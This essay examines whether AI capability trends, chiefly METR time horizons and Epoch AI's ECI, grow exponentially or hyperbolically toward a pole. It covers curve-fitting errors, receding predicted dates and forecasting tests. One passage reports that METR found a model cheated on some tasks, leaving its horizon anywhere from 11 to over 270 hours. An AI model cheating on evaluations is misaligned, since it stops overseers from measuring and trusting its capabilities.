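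The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. During 2025 the frontier time horizon rose from about one hour to about four. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR then had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours. By 2026 the shortage was among even longer tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

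With so few long tasks, a model's horizon depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. Until March 2026, METR's program penalized steep success curves, which made all the fitted curves too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds on most of the tasks, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so its horizon was too long. The penalty tended to shorten the horizons of weak models. When METR removed it, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less.

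The analyst who described this correction then tried other reasonable choices, mostly on Opus 4.6, whose horizon started at 11 hours 59 minutes.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has not published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
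| Use other shapes for the success curve | up to about 35% lower |

Improving the model's results on short tasks lowers its horizon because the fitted curve can then drop more steeply. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial for it. The logistic formula gives such failures almost no probability, so fitting them requires a shallower curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

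The result for unpublished tasks comes almost entirely from a handful of tasks that require optimising a program or a training run. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, while Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the analyst thought the scores were probably genuine. If so, a few tasks of a kind that suits a model can change its horizon by 40%.

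Errors in the human times inflate the horizons of models that reach the tasks listed as longest. METR's analyst estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates used for tasks without a human timing fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include many whose length METR overestimated, since an overestimate helps to put a task in that group. Correcting for this made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. The correction is very uncertain, and for frontier models the analyst could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

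An independent check, ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found errors in the other direction. Accounting for people who attempted a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same factor does not change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would appear too short compared with the others, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

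Changing the tasks did affect the slope. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1 in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend.

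Cheating makes a model's horizon uncertain, and adding more tasks would not fix this. METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The highest figure is more than four doublings above the lowest, or well over a year of progress at the recent pace.

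The update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, addresses the shortage of long tasks, though its full title ends with "are getting harder to measure". Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the update, which is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January. If growth were hyperbolic, the doubling time should keep shrinking. The comparison is weak evidence against hyperbolic growth, because the later figure is second-hand, METR had changed the tasks and the January figure predates the March correction.

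The update also covered work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and no comparable curve exists for tasks that call for judgment.

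### Revised scores at Epoch

By November 2026, Epoch AI was estimating the ECI with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness. The published score is the average of that range, reported with a 90% interval. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the calculation uses only benchmark results, with no assumptions about release dates or computing power. Any bend in the index over time therefore does not come from an assumption about dates.

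Two models anchor the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Their scores are fixed, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Benchmarks differ in how finely they can place a model. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark.

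Scores between the anchors can still move. The table compares Epoch's 2025 edition with the later estimates in its analysis of the frontier trend.

| Model | Released | ECI, 2025 edition | ECI, later estimate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 140.8 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 144.3 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150 (anchor) |

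The releases are about four months apart. In the 2025 edition, the gain rises from 3.5 points in the first interval to 5.7 in the second, so progress appears to speed up. In the later estimates, it falls from 4.4 points to 2.9, so progress appears to slow down. Three models are far too few to establish a trend, but revisions of two or three points were enough to reverse the curvature over most of a year. At five points per doubling, those revisions equal only about half a doubling of the horizon.

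### How large a bend the data would have to show

These errors matter more because hyperbolic growth looks surprisingly similar to exponential growth over the recent past. The table compares three hyperbolas, each with a horizon now doubling every four months, with the straight lines that stay as close as possible to them on a logarithmic chart over that period. It gives the largest gap between each hyperbola and its line.

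| Exponent q | Time to the pole | Largest gap over the past 2 years | Largest gap over the past 3½ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 months | 8% | 20% |
| 3 | 17 months | 15% | 32% |
| 1 | 6 months | 18% | 30% |

Even if a hyperbolic curve were six months from infinity, two years of perfect measurements would lie within 18% of an exponential. METR's March 2026 correction changed recent time horizons by as much as that. Using only unpublished tasks instead of all tasks changed Opus 4.6's horizon by twice as much, and METR estimates that the uncertainty from task selection is often a factor of two in each direction.

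Random errors partly cancel when a curve is fitted to many models. By a rough calculation, if 15 models spread over two years each had an independent error of up to a factor of two, the standard error on the gap would be about 15%, still as large as the gap itself. But the errors are not independent, because all the models attempt the same tasks. A few misjudged long tasks shift all the newest models together and leave the older ones in place, which bends the end of the curve as a hyperbola would. Most of the alternatives that METR's analyst tried lowered the newest 50% horizons, which would straighten the curve.

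Errors of this size are too small to explain the drop in doubling time from about seven months to about four. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures, though not on WeirdML, where it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. But a trend with a single break in 2024 produces the same drop. The data would favour a hyperbola over such a break only if the doubling time had kept shrinking since then, and the bend a hyperbola would produce over those two years or so is no larger than the errors.

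## The hyperbola fitted to METR's time horizons in 2025

In August 2025, METR put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's new GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, compared this with the previous leaders, Grok 4 at 1 hour 50 minutes and o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes, and noted that the best 80% horizon had risen only from 20 minutes to 25. A reader replied that such a small step was strong evidence against superexponential growth. Another member of the same forum concluded the opposite after fitting a hyperbola to the 50% horizons, and put its pole between November 2025 and November 2026, depending on the exponent q.

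A critic then found a mistake in the post's comparison with an exponential, and the author accepted the correction. That removed the main reason for preferring the hyperbola, but the predicted dates could still have been right. They could only be tested against later models, and the last of the dates had passed by late November 2026.

### A formula from physics

The author took the formula from the physics of phase transitions, such as water boiling or heated iron losing its magnetism. As the temperature T approaches the critical value Tc at which the change happens, several measurable quantities grow roughly as

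X ∝ 1/|T − Tc|^γ

where γ is the critical exponent. One of these quantities is the correlation length, which is roughly how far apart two points in the material can be and still influence each other. The formula makes it infinite at Tc, although in practice it can't exceed the size of the sample.

A few years earlier, the same author had suggested that technology might behave like this, with time in place of temperature. Knowledge, the level of technology and the dependence of distant people on one another would all follow a power law towards a technological singularity. The difficulty was choosing what to measure. The author warned that anyone choosing among several quantities could cherry-pick one that followed a power law, and that almost any curve would fit 10 or 20 scattered data points. The author also expected the chosen quantity to stop following the power law before the pole, as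 population had done in the 1960s. A commenter who looked at computing power found it compatible with an exponential.

In the 2025 post, the author fitted the usual formula, H = A/(tp − t)^q, to the time horizon. There were at most 15 record-setting models to fit, which was close to the situation the author had warned about. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts 17 such models under the original task suite, but at least two of them came out after GPT-5, too late for the post to include.

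The analogy also explains less than Kremer's account of population, which gave a reason why more people would mean faster growth. Nothing in the physics of boiling explains why the time horizon should lengthen faster as it gets longer. The analogy is a reason to try the formula, but the evidence for the formula has to come from the fit.

### Why the author stopped at q = 3

With q = 1, the author reported a mean squared error a third as large as the exponential's, but the curve did not fit the last few models. With q = 3, it fit both the earliest and the latest. The error kept falling until q = 40, but the author set the limit at 3 and called even that a stretch, for two reasons.

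One argument was that critical exponents in physical systems are usually of order 1. This is weak here because the exponent depends on the scale. A hyperbola with q = 3 in hours has q = 1.5 in the square root of hours, and there is no theory for deciding which scale corresponds to a physical quantity.

The other reason was the author's assumption that a model able to do month-long tasks could do any cognitive task a person can, so the horizon should become infinite within a few months of reaching one month. A larger q makes the curve bend later, which moves the pole further out and lengthens the gap between a one-month horizon and an infinite one.

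| q | Pole | Time from a one-month horizon to the pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | about 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 11.9 months |

The post credited the assumption about month-long tasks to a METR researcher, who replied that the original claim didn't mean this. The researcher had said that a naive extrapolation puts 80% horizons at a month or more by the end of the decade, but expected that by then they would be much longer and artificial general intelligence would have arrived. The post also stated the assumption for tasks done with 80% reliability but fitted its curve to 50% horizons, which for GPT-5 were more than five times as long.

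METR's reasons for caring about a one-month horizon were more modest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the retitled version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, defines a month as 167 working hours. It notes that new employees begin to finish onboarding and produce economic value after about that long, so a model with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up context as they do. The paper doesn't suggest that longer tasks would then pose no further difficulty.

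The dates in 2025 and 2026 therefore depended heavily on the limit of 3. In the author's fits, higher exponents and later poles matched the data better. The author claimed only that a pole would mark the point at which AI could do any cognitive task of a professional software engineer, which need not include the sort of research breakthrough that comes once in several years.

### Errors on two different scales

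The critic read the author's published code and found that it fitted the two curves differently. It fitted the hyperbola by minimising the squared errors in hours, but fitted the exponential as a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons and only afterwards measured the errors in hours.

Either method is legitimate, but they weight the models differently. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% miss counts the same for every model. In hours, a 20% miss on GPT-5 is 27 minutes, while a 20% miss on GPT-4, which METR then put at 5.4 minutes, is about one minute. After squaring, the GPT-5 miss counts more than 600 times as much. A fit to logarithms gives the longest horizons no such extra weight, so the post had judged the exponential by an error measure that its fit did not minimize.

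The critic repeated the fit of the exponential in hours and compared the total squared errors.

| Curve | Fitted to | Total squared error, measured in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, as in the post | logarithms | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | hours | 0.21 |
| Exponential, refitted | hours | 0.11 |

In an earlier comment, the critic gave 0.141 for the q = 2 hyperbola and 0.107 for the refitted exponential. The exponential's figure stayed the same, but the critic didn't explain why the hyperbola's changed. The exponential fits better either way, by a factor of about 1.3 with the earlier figures and about 2 with the later ones.

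This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. A 27-minute miss on GPT-5 alone would produce an error of 0.21, and a 20-minute miss would produce 0.11. METR gave GPT-5 an interval of 68 to 281 minutes at the time, so a seven-minute difference on one model is too small to show which growth law is right. From the comparison in hours, we can conclude only that the hyperbola had lost its apparent advantage.

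The comparison was less close in logarithms, where the critic's fit of the q = 2 hyperbola had a total error of about 6.9, much worse than either exponential, because the hyperbola is too flat in the early years. Readers can check this by reconstructing the curves from the post's table. Each row gives the pole and the time at which H reaches one month, which together determine A. With a month of 167 hours, all five reconstructed curves give GPT-5 a horizon between 2 hours 15 minutes and 2 hours 21 minutes, so the reconstruction is probably right. The q = 2 curve gives about 6.5 minutes for November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Lee puts the horizon of GPT-3.5, the model behind it, at about 30 seconds.

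The critic's result agreed with METR's own earlier comparison of the two curves. The author acknowledged a big error in a note at the top of the post, but kept the argument from phase transitions while saying that it had no experimental confirmation so far. In a further note, the author accepted that any fit should also take METR's confidence intervals into account.

The author's results for large q could have revealed the problem. As q rises and the pole recedes, a hyperbola approaches an exponential. In the reconstructed curves, the next doubling after GPT-5 takes 45 days for q = 1, 96 for q = 3 and 111 for q = 5, compared with 137 for the refitted exponential. At q = 40 the pole would be more than twenty years away, and the curve would hardly differ from an exponential over the few years of data. The fit kept improving up to q = 40, so it was moving towards an exponential. If hyperbolas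 with large q had errors below 0.21, some exponential must have had an error about that low too, and 1.29 could not have been the lowest error for an exponential.

These results did not prove that growth was exponential. The critic also fitted a double exponential, which looked almost identical to the exponential and had a very similar error but predicted much faster growth later. A sigmoid had a lower error, helped by an extra adjustable constant, and predicted much slower growth. The critic therefore recommended the exponential only for short extrapolations. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later re-analysis, similarly found that linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating curves fit equally well. The linear curve reaches a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 (a 95% interval), and the quadratic one between July 2028 and March 2032.

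### Both curves against later models

The refitted exponential has a growth rate of 1.8421 a year, which gives a doubling time of four and a half months, and it passes through one hour on 27 February 2025. The table compares it with the reconstructed hyperbolas at the release dates of four later models. The table includes q = 5, which the author had ruled out. The q = 1 curve had already passed its pole by the time of these releases.

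| Model | Release | Exponential | q = 2 | q = 3 | q = 5 | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 3.8 hours | 6.0 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.3 hours | 2.9 hours (TH1.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 3.9 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.4 hours | 4.8 hours (TH1.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5.6 hours | 21 hours | 10 hours | 7.4 hours | 12 hours (TH1.1) |
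| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 16 hours | past its pole | 580 hours | 48 hours | about a working week (press report) |

The q = 1 hyperbola soon proved wrong. Thirteen days after its pole, the date when it predicted an infinite time horizon, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which set a record with a horizon of less than three hours. The exponential also predicted too long a horizon for that model, but too short a one for Opus 4.5, which came out five days later. Differences between companies' models can easily be larger than the differences between these curves.

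The q = 3 hyperbola forecast horizons fairly well until February 2026. It came closer than the exponential for both Claude models, and the exponential gave less than half the measured horizon of Opus 4.6. Part of that shortfall comes from the change of task suite, since the critic had fitted TH1.0 values and METR measured Opus 4.6 with TH1.1. The new suite lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the whole exponential by the same percentage would bring its forecast for Opus 4.6 to 8.7 hours, which is still too low.

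The measurement was too uncertain to favour either curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which contains every forecast in that row, though the exponential's only barely. Its author, a forecaster surprised by the result, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because the figures for how long people take on long tasks are more often guesses. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes using only unpublished tasks, which is closer to the exponential's 5.6 hours than to the hyperbola's 10.

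The jump in the 50% horizon did not appear at 80% reliability. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's statement that Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Growth at the exponential's rate from GPT-5's 25 minutes would have produced a horizon of about 43 minutes. METR attributed the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons to a flatter success curve, because Opus did unusually well on the longer tasks.

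Some of that contrast may come from the logistic formula. The occasional failures on very easy tasks that inflate the 50% horizon also shorten the 80% horizon. METR found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models. When it tested curves on task families left out of the fit, a version with the same steepness for every model predicted best. Under that version, the ratio between the two horizons is fixed, so one cannot accelerate without the other. In the winter of 2025–26, one of METR's two published series gave some support for a hyperbola and the other gave none, although both were based on the same attempts at the same tasks.

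The pole of the q = 2 fit fell on 6 May 2026. Two days later METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This was weak evidence against the pole, because the suite's longest tasks take 30 hours, and longer ones are needed to distinguish a 100-hour horizon from an infinite one.

Kinniment and colleagues published those with their update on 20 November 2026, five days after the q = 3 pole. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra, so the horizon was still finite after all three poles that the post had considered plausible.

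The author expected the law to stop holding before the horizon reached infinity, so it would be a little unfair to judge the hyperbola only by its failure to get there. But the q = 3 curve also predicted that the horizon would reach one month on about 27 July 2026. Astra came out more than five weeks after that date with a horizon of about a quarter of a month. The curve's value at Astra's release was 580 hours, or three and a half working months, so the press report of Astra's horizon would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten for the curve to be right.

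The exponential also missed Astra, by a factor of about two and a half in the other direction. That doesn't by itself count against exponential growth, because a steeper exponential does better. One that passes through the same starting point and doubles every 3.4 months gives 6 hours for Opus 4.5, just under 10 for Opus 4.6 and 40 at Astra's release. But this rate was chosen after the results were known, so the curve is a description rather than a successful forecast. The same objection applies to picking out the q = 5 hyperbola because its 48-hour figure now looks good.

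Still, the q = 5 curve has not failed yet. It reaches a time horizon of one month in mid-December 2026 and goes to infinity, its pole, on 11 December 2027. The critic's exponential doesn't reach one month until about 9 December 2027. If the best models are still well short of month-long tasks in early 2027, the q = 5 hyperbola will have failed too, almost a year before its pole.

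## Why the predicted date moves as data are added

The 2025 fits to METR's time horizon put the pole anywhere from November 2025 to December 2027, depending on q, although they all used the same data. The choice of q mattered so much because a hyperbola is nearly exponential well before the pole, and the predicted date depends on the small difference between the two curves. For the same reason, the date moves when new data are added.

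### How little of the curve depends on the pole

Let t be time counted from the middle of the record, T the time from there to the pole, and H0 the horizon at the middle. Then

ln H = ln H0 − q·ln(1 − t/T)

and the standard series for the logarithm turns this into

ln H = ln H0 + q·(t/T + t²/2T² + t³/3T³ + ...)

The first term in the brackets is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so by itself it describes exponential growth at the rate r = q/T. Evidence of a pole can come only from the remaining terms, which bend the line upward. When the record is short compared with T, nearly all of the bend comes from the second term, q·t²/2T².

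A forecaster sees even less than that, because a slightly different straight line absorbs part of the bend. For a record of length w, some exponential stays within about q·w²/16T² of the hyperbola, measured in natural logarithms, where 0.1 is roughly 10%. If q is 10 and T is five years, H doubles about every four months. One year of data then departs from the closest exponential by at most about 2.5%, and two years by four times as much, about 10%. If the pole were twice as far away and the growth rate were the same, these gaps would be half as large.

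### Trading the exponent against the date

Any two hyperbolas with the same ratio of q to T have the same first term. The table shows three hyperbolas that grow at the same rate in the middle of a two-year record, with H doubling about every four months.

| q | Pole, in years after the last data point | Largest gap from an exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 20% |
| 10 | 4 | 11% |
| 20 | 9 | 5% |

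After small adjustments to level and growth rate, the first two curves stay within about 8% of each other over the whole record, although their poles are two years apart, and the last two stay within about 5%, although their poles are five years apart. The errors in METR's horizons are far larger than these 8% and 5% differences.

Since T = q/r, adding 1 to the exponent q moves the pole later by 1/r. In the 2025 fits, each such increase from q = 2 upwards moved the pole 193 to 196 days later. The critic's exponential for the same data has a growth rate of 1.84 a year, which makes 1/r 198 days. We can therefore estimate how fast the horizon was growing from the spacing of the dates, but we could also get this from an exponential fit.

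To choose among the dates, the fit has to measure the bend itself. If c is the coefficient of t² in the series, then c = r/2T, and so

T = r/2c

The time to the pole is thus a growth rate divided by a small and uncertain number. With r at 2 a year and c at 0.2, the pole is five years from the middle of the record. If c could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the pole could be anywhere from 3.3 to 10 years away. If c could be zero, the pole has no latest possible date. An interval that reflects the uncertainty in c usually stretches much further into the future than towards the present.

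Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had this problem with population and economic data. When they fitted the pole and the exponent together, they found many solutions whose typical errors differed by a few percent at most. They therefore fixed the pole at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn. Later dates fitted the recent population figures better and the early ones worse. When they let the date vary and added a constant to the formula, the best fit had its pole in 2078 and an exponent q of 1.9, compared with the 2026 and 0.99 that von Foerster and colleagues had found. Yet for 1960 the two formulas give nearly the same growth rate, 1.6% and 1.5% a year.

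Statisticians call a model sloppy if some combinations of its constants hardly affect how well it fits. *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (Brée, Challet and Peirano, 2010) examines a curve that some physicists use to forecast stock-market crashes, a power law with a pole and added oscillations. For the 1987 crash in Hong Kong, the fitting error was at least a billion times more sensitive to some combinations of the seven constants than to others. The date of the pole was among the constants that affected the fit least, which explains why adding or deleting a single data point can change whether the fit indicates a bubble. Removing the oscillations made the date slightly less precise, so they are not the cause of the problem.

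### How a break in the trend produces a receding pole

Noise is only half of the trouble. If growth isn't hyperbolic, perfectly accurate data also move the pole.

Suppose a score rises by 7 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for the next two, which is roughly the change Epoch AI found in the ECI when reasoning models arrived. The two stretches are centred on years 1 and 3. A forecaster who suspects a pole fits

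y = a + b/(tp − t)

which is the hyperbola that Epoch AI included in its own comparison of growth curves. Its slope is b/(tp − t)². If x is the time from the second centre to the pole, matching both slopes requires

((x + 2)/x)² = 14/7 = 2

so x = 2/(√2 − 1), or 4.8 years. The pole falls late in year 8 of the record.

Now the score rises by another 14 points in the fifth year. The trend hasn't changed, but the second stretch is longer and its centre is half a year later. The centres are now 2.5 years apart, so x is 2.5/(√2 − 1), or 6.0 years. The increase in x and the shift of the centre together move the pole about 1.7 years later.

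| Years of data | Predicted pole (years from the start) | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.8 | 3.8 years |
| 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 years |
| 6 | 11.2 | 5.2 years |
| 8 | 14.7 | 6.7 years |

Each year that passes lengthens the time left until the predicted date by about 0.7 years. The time left also grows if the hyperbola is fitted to the total gain in each stretch instead of the slope at its centre. The pole then lies at exactly twice the length of the record, so four years of data put it at year 8 and five years put it at year 10.

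The hyperbola fitted after four years predicted a rise of about 30 points in the fifth year, which was badly wrong. Refitting hides this failure. The new curve passes close to all the old data, including the point the first curve missed, and its pole is a few years ahead, so someone who publishes only the latest fit never has to report a wrong date.

The fitted pole moves at other speeds for other kinds of growth. For a hyperbola with a given q, the time left until the pole equals the growth rate divided by the speed at which the growth rate is rising. On a true hyperbola this time shrinks by one day every day, so the predicted date does not change. On a double exponential the growth rate rises by a constant percentage each year, which keeps the time left constant and moves the predicted date one day later every day.

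A predicted pole that moves back by more than a month for each month of new data is typical of a trend with a break, but steadily rising growth rates produce the same pattern. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the quantity would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential but finite on every date. A hyperbola matched to the growth rate after three months would have its pole at month 6, and one matched after four months would have it at month 8. The receding date rules out a fixed pole in both cases, but other evidence is needed to distinguish a break from steadily rising growth rates.

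A slowdown has the same effect. The population forecast of 1960 used data up to 1958. The free fit by Johansen and Sornette used data up to 1998, 40 years more, and put the pole 51 years later.

### A date derived from counting papers

In February 2026 Cam Pedersen published *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking post with a countdown and a date precise to the millisecond. The jokes surround a sensible test. Pedersen collected five series:

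- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys, on a logarithmic scale
- the time between major model releases, inverted so that shorter gaps count as progress
- the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour posted on the preprint server arXiv in the preceding twelve months
- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot

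Each series had its own a and b in the formula above, and all five shared one pole. When Pedersen minimised the total error, the best-fitting date was always the last one in the search range, however far the range extended. As the pole moves further away, the hyperbola approaches a straight line over the record. Its slope in the middle of the record is b/T², so if b grows in step with T², the slope stays the same while the bend disappears. Noisy data that rise in a straight line therefore fit better as the pole moves away, and the limit of the search range determines the resulting date.

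To avoid this problem, Pedersen tested each series separately. For each candidate date, the test fits the best hyperbola and records R², the share of the variation that the curve explains. If the series bends towards a pole, R² peaks at a finite date. If R² keeps rising as the candidate date moves later, a straight line fits at least as well, and there is no evidence of a pole in the series.

Only the count of papers had a peak, and that peak set the date, a Tuesday in 2034. The date moved to the edge of the search range without that series and did not change when any other was left out. The Copilot series could not affect the date because it had only two data points, and a hyperbola with two free constants can pass through both wherever the pole is. Pedersen later corrected three MMLU scores after a reader found mistakes in them, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond. Pedersen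 concludes that human excitement about AI is accelerating towards a pole while the machines improve steadily.

Even the claim about excitement is too strong, because the peak test compares a hyperbola only with a straight line, and exponential growth passes it too. At any moment, a quantity growing at a constant rate r has the same slope and curvature as one of these hyperbolas with its pole 2/r ahead. For a count that rises by 25% a year, that pole is always about nine years away. A pole eight years ahead is therefore what one would expect if the number of papers were growing by a fairly constant percentage each year. Repeating the fit each year would help distinguish the two, since under exponential growth the predicted date would move back by about a year every year.

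The peak test also depends on the scale. Tokens per dollar rise in a straight line only after Pedersen takes logarithms, so the series grows exponentially. Without the logarithm, one extreme model would have dominated the fit.

### Refits of AI capability data

Epoch AI has come close to running the refitting test on four measures of capability, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. It fitted a hyperbola and seven other curves to a handful of early models, scored their predictions for later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. Its report compares the curves' prediction errors but does not track the hyperbola's pole from one fit to the next.

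METR's doubling times allow a rough version of the test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's January figures as 196 days for 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and 131 days for the period since 2023 (107 to 161). The midpoints of these periods, mid-2022 and mid-2024, are about two years apart. On a hyperbola the doubling time is proportional to the time left before the pole, so the time left must have fallen by about a third over those two years, from about six years to four. That puts the pole in mid-2028, with a q of about 8.

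METR also calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, a period whose midpoint is about half a year later still. Comparing this with the 131-day doubling time puts the pole around the beginning of 2026. That date was wrong, because models released since then have finite horizons. The two comparisons use the same release of METR's data, but their predicted dates are about two and a half years apart. The longer doubling time reported in the press in November 2026 would give no pole.

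The intervals around the doubling times allow an even wider range of dates. Doubling times of 162 and 161 days would imply almost no acceleration and put the pole centuries away, whereas 223 and 107 days would put it in spring 2026. Either pairing is unlikely because the two periods share most of their models.

A single model can disrupt an estimate of the pole for the human-relative horizon, which compares models with the people METR timed. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* fitted a hyperbola to this measure and found a pole around the middle of 2026. METR then published its results for Claude Opus 4.5, which raised the record horizon from 440 minutes to 444 billion.

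The post warned against taking that number literally and recalculated it against a hypothetical group of more reliable people. This gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 36 minutes, slightly less than the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5, the newest model, was therefore either almost at the pole or no advance on its predecessor, depending on an assumption about the people it was compared with. The post also found that the statistical preference for a hyperbola over an exponential was quite sensitive to which models the fit included.

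Bayesian methods do not give a reliable date either. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a curve with a pole, and the estimated date barely moved from the range assumed before the fit.

### What refitting would show if the pole were real

An unstable predicted date shows that the data are too weak to locate a pole. A distant pole could still exist, because the same data are too weak to rule one out.

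Ord gives a more general reason, which is that observations over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a pole unless the forecaster already knows the form of the growth law. If capability A follows dA/dt = f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the present level to infinity. There is a pole if this integral is finite, and that depends on f at levels of capability far above anything anyone has measured. For example, f = A·ln A gives no pole because the logarithm of A grows exponentially, while f = A·(ln A)² gives one because the logarithm of A grows hyperbolically. Ord still counts it as some evidence for an explosion if doubling A more than doubles the speed of progress.

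This reply leaves a pole possible, but it doesn't support a forecast of a particular year, which would have to hold up as data are added. If growth were hyperbolic, successive fits would scatter around the same pole, and the interval would narrow as the record approached it.

Brée and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series from a curve with a true pole, added noise similar to that in the Hong Kong market before the 1987 crash, and refitted the curve as each series grew longer. The average estimate settled on the correct date about 60 trading days in advance. But for a single series, the standard deviation of the estimate was about half the time left before the pole, so the 95% interval ran from the present day to a date twice as far away as the pole.

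We have only one series for AI progress, so we cannot average it with 999 others. If its noise were comparable, a forecaster two years before a real pole could say only that it would come within the next four years. The interval would shrink in proportion to the time left, and the narrowing would be visible over several refits. If the pole were receding, refits would give later dates, and the interval would not narrow around any of them.

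Distinguishing a pole from a double exponential takes longer. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* finds that when prices change in discrete steps, the two are essentially indistinguishable until the time left before the singularity is comparable to a single step. For AI, the nearest equivalent of a step is probably the few months between record-setting models.

A steady predicted date does not show that the curve still describes current growth. Johansen and Sornette fitted a hyperbola with oscillations to eight versions of the world population record, made by dropping up to three points at either end or adding one. Seven versions put the pole within ten years of 2052, and only the one ending in 1970 differed significantly. The refits agreed largely because they shared most of their data. Population growth had already slowed by then. Johansen and Sornette's simpler curve,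 with its pole in 2078, required growth of about 2.2% a year in the early 1990s, but the rise from 5 to 6 billion between 1987 and 1999 averaged 1.5% a year. They interpreted the slowdown as the rounding-off expected near a real critical point.

A fair test on AI data would therefore take a single edition of the scores, cut it off at successive dates, and record the pole, its interval and the forecast for the next model at each cutoff. Using different editions would mix revisions of old scores with the effect of new data. Epoch's procedure already avoids this problem, so the pole dates from its successive hyperbola fits would provide most of the missing test.

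## Which curves predict later models best

Forecasting tests a growth law more directly than checking whether a hyperbola's pole stays in place when the curve is refitted, because a close fit to the past is weak evidence for any particular curve. The quadratic y = a + bt + ct² has one more adjustable constant than the straight line y = a + bt and becomes that line when c = 0. Its best fit is therefore never worse than the line's, even if the data are just a straight line plus noise. The hyperbola y = a + b/(t0 − t) has the same advantage, because it approaches a straight line as its pole, t0, moves away.

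For example, suppose that three models released half a year apart score 100, 103 and 107 on some index. A quadratic fits all three scores exactly and predicts 112 and 118 for the next two models. The best straight line misses the three scores by up to a third of a point and predicts about 110 and 114. If the next two models do score 110 and 114, the quadratic's predictions are off by 2 and 4 points, even though it fit the earlier scores better than the line did.

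An out-of-sample test scores curves on the second kind of error. With an expanding window it works like this:

1. Fit every curve to the first few models.
2. Compare each curve's predictions with the models released afterwards.
3. Add the next model to the fit, and repeat until the data run out.
4. Average the errors of each curve over all the rounds.

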